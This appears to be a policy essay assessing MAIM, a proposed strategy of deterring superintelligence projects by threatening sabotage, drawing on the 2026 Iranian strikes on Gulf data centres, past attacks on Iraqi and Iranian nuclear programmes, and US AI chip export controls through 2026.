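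*q* × *p* × *s* × *H* > *C* + *r* × *R*

On the left, *q* is the chance that the attacker has correctly identified a dangerous project, *p* is the chance that such a project would end in disaster for the attacker, *s* is the chance that the attack would prevent that disaster, and *H* is the harm the disaster would do. On the right, *C* is the direct cost of the attack, *r* is the chance of retaliation, and *R* is the harm retaliation would do.

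The numbers below are purely illustrative. In every row, *H* is 1,000, *p* is 20%, *C* is 10 and *R* is 400.

| Case | *q* | *s* | *r* | Harm averted | Cost | Believable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good intelligence, lasting damage | 90% | 60% | 20% | 108 | 90 | Yes |
| Poor detection | 50% | 60% | 20% | 60 | 90 | No |
| Rapid rebuilding | 90% | 20% | 20% | 36 | 90 | No |
| Retaliation more likely | 90% | 60% | 30% | 108 | 130 | No |

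Poor detection matters because the attacker risks retaliation even if it hits a harmless site. With the other figures in the first row unchanged, the attacker would have to be more than 75% sure of its target. If *H* were 10,000, the threat would be believable in all four cases. A rival would therefore have to guess how much harm the attacker expected from superintelligence.

### Recognising a dangerous project

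In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis tests the scheme against seven conditions for successful deterrence. He co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty but speaks here for himself, not the institute. He argues that deterrence needs a red line that the other side can monitor, and that fully automated AI research is a poor one because AI takes over research gradually and no single step clearly crosses the line. Developers also often improve a model considerably after training, so early tests can miss what it will be able to do, and a foreign government has even less information than the developers.

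Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centres but could miss better algorithms, which can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Washington might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and sabotaging it as a bid for superintelligence. If each side fears such an attack, each has a reason to strike first.

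Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which is long enough to respond. They also argue that red lines can be vague, since the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks might provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Finally, they argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

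The first answer is reasonable but depends on forecasts. The second is weak because everyone can see a national blackout, whereas people outside a company may not notice when its research becomes fully automated. The third is partly right, since governments would spy on and fear each other anyway. But MAIM makes sabotage an accepted response to that fear, so it needs better evidence than a policy of waiting does.

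Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow inspections, which could supply evidence of their progress. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat is not credible until the attacker can see what it is threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax", so espionage could supply the evidence for a while without inspections. It would work less well once the labs improved their security, and Arnold warns that spying to measure a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its technology.

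Even willing inspectors would lack a good test for whether an AI system is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty told two outwardly identical missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement exists for AI. Abecassis would therefore set the red line much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, and accept the loss of some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier red lines. Earlier red lines are probably the best fix available, although they would make MAIM resemble MIRI's treaty, which limits computing power.

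### Rebuilding and retaliation

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Abecassis notes that developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them, though he acknowledges that the sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere.

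In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, points out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. If a project costs 50 and has a 30% chance of surviving sabotage and winning a prize worth 1,000, its expected gain is still 250, compared with zero for giving up. To deter such a state, its rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project, which Abecassis considers much more likely to lead to war.

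Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state, because the state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions if it kept going. These are real benefits, but they come from slowing a rival down. Hendrycks and Khoja also make the stronger claim that MAIM would deter a rival, but they support it only with their belief that no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a firm response.

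Retaliation is a harder problem. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that sabotaging an American project was too risky. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Washington could make this threat explicit and protect its data centres, though they admit this would be risky too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, in which threats to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure would let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, since it would deter sabotage.

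Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", or on anyone identifying who carried out the sabotage. That is true of the saboteur's threat, but the target can still retaliate, and the saboteur has to take that into account. Their power-grid example supports the critics, because if fear of a nuclear response protects the American grid from cyberattack, it could protect American data centres too. Covert sabotage would reduce the risk of retaliation. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to serve as warnings, which won't work if the target mistakes the sabotage for a software bug.

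*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race, but warns that deterrence would be dangerously unstable if projects became so resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage that only the threat of missiles remained.

Rehman and colleagues also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, because a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war. Their argument has moral force if a government is trying to dominate everyone else. But it has little basis in the UN Charter, which permits self-defence only against an armed attack, and it leaves each government to judge its rival's motives. Americans who accept it would also have to accept China's right to sabotage OpenAI or Google on the same grounds.

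### Iran's strikes on data centres in 2026

The first physical attacks on large commercial data centres came in a war that was not about superintelligence. Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

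AWS reported structural damage, power cuts and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites that back each other up, but the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three sites at once. As a result, the standard recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The outages disrupted banks, businesses and consumers.

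At the end of April, 37 AWS services in the UAE were still disrupted, and Amazon expected repairs to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). A second Bahraini zone failed that month, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. By mid-September, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

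Reports of later attacks vary in reliability. Egypt Independent counted at least five data centres in the Gulf region that Iran or the United States had attacked, including one in Iran. Dubai denied Iran's claim that it had hit an Oracle site, while Bahrain confirmed a strike on Batelco, an AWS partner, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on AWS's status page.

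These attacks support Hendrycks and colleagues on one point, by showing that drones can put a data centre out of action for more than six months, at least where a war hampers repairs. They also support Wildeford and Delaney, because most customers moved their computing elsewhere. An AI developer with saved copies of its model could do the same, but it would need a very large number of spare chips to continue training at the same speed. The strikes provide little evidence about whether threats deter AI projects, because Iran was not trying to stop one.

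### Resilience as an alternative

By September, the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. MAIM requires governments to leave their sites exposed, but those that have seen such attacks may be reluctant to do so.

Two of the RAND critics have since argued for resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI industry and its surroundings better able to withstand disruption. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

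A country that could lose a data centre without losing its AI programme would have less reason to strike first, and a mistaken attack on it would do less damage. But the same protection would help a reckless government finish a dangerous project, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as a sign of hostile intent. Whether resilience is safer than sabotage depends largely on how long the first country to build superintelligence would stay ahead. Resilience would be much safer if rivals could catch up within a few months. But spare data centres would not protect a country from a rival's permanent lead, so it would still be tempted to attack. A practical advantage of resilience is that a country can start on it alone, without threatening anyone.

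## Attacks on the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran

Most of the evidence on using force to stop another country from developing a technology comes from nuclear programmes in the Middle East. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, a computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges in about 2009, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Supporters of using coercion to control AI cite the Iranian cases as precedents.

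A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Reactors produce plutonium as they burn uranium fuel, and a chemical plant can then extract it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% in weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, which are checks on their nuclear material by the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

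### The Osirak reactor

Iraq bought Osirak, a research reactor, from France in 1976 and built it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. On 7 June 1981, Israeli F-16s destroyed it, killing ten Iraqis and a French technician. Iraq said the reactor was for science, but Israel believed it served a secret weapons programme and called the raid self-defence. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel also argued that it had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could cause a meltdown.

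Twelve days later, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously rejected this defence. Its *Resolution 487 (1981)* "strongly" condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. It noted that Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and that the IAEA was satisfied with its safeguards there, whereas Israel had never joined the treaty.

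The Council also called the attack a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. Countries admit inspectors partly to show that their programmes are peaceful, and they have less reason to admit them if an inspected reactor can still be bombed.

Later evidence suggests that Israel was partly right about Iraq's intentions but wrong about the reactor. According to *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq wanted Osirak to gain the know-how for a larger reactor that it might one day run without safeguards. It did not plan to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak itself. USC Dornsife notes that France had also promised to shut Osirak down if it detected military use. The danger was therefore years away, and the raid was preventive rather than pre-emptive.

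### Stuxnet

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter uranium-235. Stuxnet was a computer worm written to break the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. The plant's controls were not connected to the internet, so the worm probably arrived on USB sticks. It searched for the particular controllers and motor drives used at Natanz and left other machines running normally.

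One version raised the rotors from their usual 1,064 turns a second to 1,410 for 15 minutes. About four weeks later it slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes, then repeated the cycle. Such changes strain the rotors until some fail. An older version closed valves to build up gas pressure while showing operators a recording of normal readings.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 and early 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, suggested that the Stuxnet worm was the cause. American officials told the New York Times in 2012 that the sabotage had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but other experts doubted this because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising through 2010. By September 2010, the worm had spread to about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran,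 and security companies were publishing details of how it worked.

Journalists have traced Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Neither government has acknowledged responsibility, so neither has offered a legal justification. A group of international lawyers convened by NATO's cyber defence centre agreed in 2013 that Stuxnet was a use of force. They disagreed on whether it was an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to self-defence. Stuxnet killed nobody, which was a great advantage over bombing.

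Later sabotage may have led Iran to enrich uranium further. In April 2021, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel, and within a week it began enriching to 60% for the first time. It was also seeking leverage in talks with the West at the time, so the explosion may mainly have given it an occasion to take this step.

### The strikes of June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. By the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kg of this material is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

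Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%, which is weapons grade, because there is far more unwanted uranium to remove in the early stages. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Producing 42 kg at 60% from natural uranium takes about 5,300 units if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Turning that into 24 kg at 90% takes only about 54 more, with waste at 20%. If an advanced Iranian centrifuge performs five units a year, 174 of them could complete this last step in just over three weeks, so a small hidden plant would be enough.

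On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement. The joint Western statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) says Iran had left important questions unanswered for more than six years. The same day as the board's finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day.

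Israel bombed Natanz and Isfahan and killed senior officers and nuclear scientists. On 22 June, American bombers dropped fourteen 13.6-tonne bombs, most of them on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. The war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, by the Iranian government's count, and about 30 in Israel.

Israel said it was stopping an imminent threat to its existence, and the United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence. The claim of imminence was weak, because the US director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel had a better argument that the campaign was part of an armed conflict already under way, citing the missile exchanges of April and October 2024, but those had ended eight months earlier. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA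 Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the strikes illegal.

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Estimates of the delay to the programme varied widely at first, from a few months in a leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency to one to two years in a later estimate by the Pentagon.

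### Iran after the strikes

In late June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Some inspections resumed that autumn, and in November the IAEA (2025) reported that it had visited many of the undamaged sites. But the agency stopped all inspections in February 2026 because of the military conflict. A new war began on 28 February, and attackers hit nuclear sites again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

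The fighting also endangered a reactor in another country. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that a drone had damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May, and that the plant then needed diesel generators for backup. Radiation levels stayed normal.

The 440 kg of highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for, and inspectors have not verified it since June 2025. The US government evidently assumes that much of it survived, because it has made the material central to peace talks. In early June 2026 it insisted that Iran hand over the uranium, according to Naharnet's *Rubio says enriched uranium key issue in Iran talks, no deal yet* (2026). AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that two weeks later, US officials described a memorandum that would require Iran at least to dilute it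 in return for a sanctions waiver. By late September, the talks had stalled.

On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Council. Iran's president said the country would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

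By November, the IAEA still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, and said it was "increasingly concerned". Its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. Iran's ambassador to the agency said that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The ambassador's claim is partly right, because inspectors lost track of the uranium only because of the war and Iran's response to it, but the board had found Iran in breach the day before the first bombs fell. Western governments also say that no technical obstacle now prevents inspectors from returning.

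Iran remained in the NPT in late November, but its politicians were discussing withdrawal. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on a debate in mid-November. Ten days later, the head of parliament's national security committee said members could quickly pass an exit law once the leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). The treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

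### Research on whether attacks work

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources, including interviews with the programme's scientists, to reconstruct Iraq's nuclear work before and after the 1981 raid. She found that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was nearly able to make a bomb.

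Her account is persuasive that Iraq's effort changed, but less conclusive about why. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980 and might have started a weapons programme anyway. Scientists looking back also had reasons to describe their earlier work as innocent.

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined whether a wider set of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the targets' ability to build a bomb. The attacks ranged from Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway to Israel's destruction of a suspected Syrian reactor. Peacetime attacks caused a modest delay. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often failed operationally or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

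Only two of the attacks, both by Israel, took place in peacetime, so the finding of a modest delay rests on very few cases. Attackers also choose their targets, so the results may not apply to those that no state has attacked. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states usually bomb another country's nuclear facilities only after a history of violent conflict with it, and a government may hold back if it expects to fail.

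Judging an attack fairly requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, not just comparing the programme before and after. The researcher has to estimate how fast the programme would have grown, separate the attack's effects from those of other events such as wars and sanctions, and consider whether the attack changed the government's determination. The alternative should also be realistic, usually continued inspections and bargaining rather than doing nothing.

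Whether an attack appears to have succeeded also depends on when it is assessed. Suppose a government would need eight years to build a bomb and has a 30% chance of trying. An attack adds five years but raises the chance of trying to 60%. If every attempt succeeds, the chance of a bomb after ten years is 30% without the attack and zero with it. After fifteen years, it is still 30% without the attack but 60% with it.

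In a 2011 policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far the programme has advanced. A state with little more than a research reactor may find rebuilding too expensive. One that can already produce bomb material will rebuild faster, and its leaders have more invested in the programme and a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria fits the first part of this argument, since it never rebuilt the reactor it lost in 2007. Iran is the critical test of the second part. She also warned that an attack could speed up an Iranian bomb, but without inspections nobody outside Iran can tell whether it has.

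Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones and had the experts to rebuild. They underestimated how much of the known programme bombers could destroy, but their warning about secret facilities has proved more accurate. Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that past attacks delayed a bomb when they came well before any threat was imminent, but international law gives such early attacks the least support.

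### The disarmament of Iraq

Iraq's secret programme ended after the country invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Expecting war, Iraq began a crash effort to build a single bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. The fuel included highly enriched uranium that France had supplied for Osirak and that had survived the Israeli raid.

American planners began the 1991 Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors found more than twenty after the war. Weeks of bombing had missed much of the programme because nobody outside Iraq knew those parts existed.

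Security Council Resolution 687 made the ceasefire depend on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA inspected the nuclear sites, with help from a new UN commission. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who had found trucks carrying enrichment equipment, and in September they held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days over documents about weapon design. The inspectors nevertheless had the main weapons laboratory destroyed, and by February 1994 they had removed the last of the highly enriched uranium. A US-led investigation concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and never restarted it.

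Inspectors did most of the disarming, but they depended on coercion. Iraq would probably not have admitted them without its military defeat, and sanctions and the threat of more bombing helped keep them there. The sanctions also caused severe hardship among Iraqi civilians.

Iraq's disarmament did not prevent another war. In March 2003, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, but the United States and Britain invaded that month, largely because they believed Iraq still had banned weapons. The war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 people. Any assessment of preventive force has to weigh such mistakes against any delays it achieves elsewhere.

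### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, disconnected roughly two thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. American officials calculated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

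| | Under the agreement, 2016 | Just before the strikes, June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% | Unknown |
| Enriched uranium | At most 300 kg, as a uranium compound | 440 kg at 60%, plus several tonnes at lower levels | Unverified |
| Enrichment sites in operation | Natanz | Natanz and Fordow | None confirmed |
| Inspectors' access | All declared sites, with extra monitoring | Declared sites, with reduced monitoring | Bushehr only |

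The agreement reduced both Iran's capacity and the uncertainty about it, without killing anyone. The strikes reduced known capacity further, and a year and a half later no enrichment plant is confirmed to be working. But the strikes also greatly increased the uncertainty, and a hidden stock of uranium enriched to 60% is more dangerous than a larger stock of low-enriched uranium under inspection.

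Bargaining also had weaknesses. Many of the agreement's limits would have expired after ten or fifteen years, and it depended on governments' continued support. President Trump withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. Diplomacy probably doesn't deserve all the credit for the agreement either, since sanctions, and possibly sabotage, helped persuade Iran to negotiate. But much of the stockpile that Israel and the United States wanted to eliminate in 2025 was produced after the American withdrawal, so a fair comparison should include keeping the agreement as an alternative to war.

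### What AI data centres have in common with nuclear sites

Osirak and Natanz were large, fixed and known to foreign intelligence services. The biggest AI data centres are just as exposed. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their reactor project at one site, so a single raid was enough to destroy it. Computing work is often easier to move, as Amazon's customers found after Iran's attacks in 2026.

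Iraq's dependence on foreign suppliers made the damage last longer. After the raid on Osirak, France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme, and Iraq could not build a replacement on its own. Most countries would be in a similar position if they lost their advanced AI chips and could not buy more. But Iran makes its own centrifuges, and China increasingly makes its own chips, so an attack on either is less likely to cause a lasting shortage.

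Uranium can be moved and hidden, as Iran may have done, but moving a 440 kg stockpile does not make it larger. A developer, by contrast, can copy a trained AI model abroad before an attack, so destroying chips would at most limit how many copies could run at once.

Without an AI equivalent of measuring enrichment, a government that followed the historical pattern and struck early would bomb a site that looked much like any other data centre and might also serve hospitals and banks. Unlike Iraq and Iran, the two leading AI powers could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

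## US controls on AI chips and the pressure on other countries to join

The United States has tried to slow China's AI industry through export licensing. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it requires many companies in other countries to obey the same restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes the rules and decides on licence applications.

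### One chip, three countries

The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Suppose a British company designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a data-centre operator in Thailand buys it. The chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. The sale still needs an American licence if it meets three conditions:

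1. The chip is powerful enough. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800, and the British chip scores 10,000.
2. American technology helped to produce it. Using certain American software or know-how is enough, and so is using a "major component" of a factory that itself derives from American technology. BIS's *Reexports and Offshore Transactions* defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single machine can meet the condition. Almost every advanced chip factory has machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA.
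3. The destination or the buyer is one that BIS restricts. Thailand has been such a destination since 19 November 2026, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Before that, a Thai buyer needed a licence only if it or its parent had its headquarters in China or another restricted country.

If BIS refuses the licence, shipping the chip from Taiwan to Thailand breaks American law, even if Britain, Taiwan and Thailand all allow the sale.

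The older *de minimis* test depends on how much controlled American content a product contains. The foreign direct product rule depends on how the product was made, regardless of the American share of its value (Timewell, 2026). The rule has 11 versions for different products and destinations. The version BIS issued in December 2024 for chipmaking machines is especially broad. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), it can cover a foreign machine merely because it contains something from a plant with American-derived equipment. Most microchip factories have such equipment, so one ordinary chip in a machine's control panel could bring the machine under the rule.

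### The Entity List and the penalties

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that others may not supply without a licence. It added Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, in 2019. An August 2020 rule extended the restriction to foreign goods made with American technology, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries. Chip factories anywhere then needed a licence to send them finished chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports. In December 2024 BIS added 140 entries, including companies in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

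Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation, and the civil penalty can be twice the value of the sale. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling its foreign-made drives to Huawei.

American courts cannot easily imprison a manager who stays in Taiwan, but BIS can cut off the manager's company from American goods. It did this to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in April 2018 after ZTE broke a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped, and it paid $1 billion to have the ban lifted. A chip factory that lost its American spare parts, software updates and repair engineers would probably fare no better, so few foreign companies would risk a ban to serve one Chinese customer.

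### Controls from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rules covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. They also restricted Americans from helping to develop or produce certain chips in China. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a law journal article, explains that Washington expected the rules to work because every high-end chip has some American connection and China had no equivalent of its own. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips for the Chinese market, which BIS restricted a year later. By then Chinese companies had bought many of them, and DeepSeek used some to train DeepSeek-V3.

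The United States needed allies to join its controls on chipmaking machines, because if only American companies had stopped selling, Japanese and Dutch competitors could have taken many of their orders. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch government had never licensed ASML's most advanced type, EUV, for export to China. After months of American lobbying, Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same in September for the better models of an older type of lithography machine, immersion DUV.

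Japan and the Netherlands formally made their own decisions about joining the US controls, but the United States could have applied its foreign direct product rule to their companies if they had refused. It made this choice explicit in December 2024, when it extended the rule to more chipmaking machines but exempted countries with similar controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes these exemptions as a reward. They also worked as a threat, since a country that relaxed its controls could lose its exemption.

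In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide for advanced AI chips and the weights of some AI models. Eighteen close allies would have had almost unrestricted access to chips, while most other countries faced caps, generally equal to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. Those countries could have obtained more by accepting security conditions. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. American companies and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

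### Sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. It reversed this in July, and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Beijing then urged Chinese companies not to buy the chip.

In January 2026 BIS went further and began to review sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments to China of half the number sold for use in the United States. Sellers must also show that American customers have enough supply, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on the same class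 of chips at the same time. Because the chips had to enter the country for testing before export, the tariff gave the government a share of the sales.

### The position in December 2026

By November 2026, BIS was tightening the rules again with a rule that requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, all of which it considers likely routes to China. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. One day after the announcement, AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that Singapore's government was studying the details.

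The largest change restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent chips. They could not buy the best chips but could often use ones in other countries over the internet. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million. Each H100 scores 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

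Congress may add to these controls. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most sophisticated chipmaking tools that China can still buy. It would also restrict support for machines already there, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to align their controls before the United States imposed its rules on their companies.

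### Evidence from Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated the size of one of China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to calculate how much power the buildings at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, could use, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were in operation, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% (3% to 12%) of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

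Epoch AI lists the world's largest site in August 2024 at 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger is about two years and three months behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The world's largest site passed that level between September 2024 and February 2025, so the gap would grow to about three years.

Total production shows an even wider gap. The table gives estimates by Epoch AI.

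| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's 2026 output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. BIS restricted this memory in December 2024. Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

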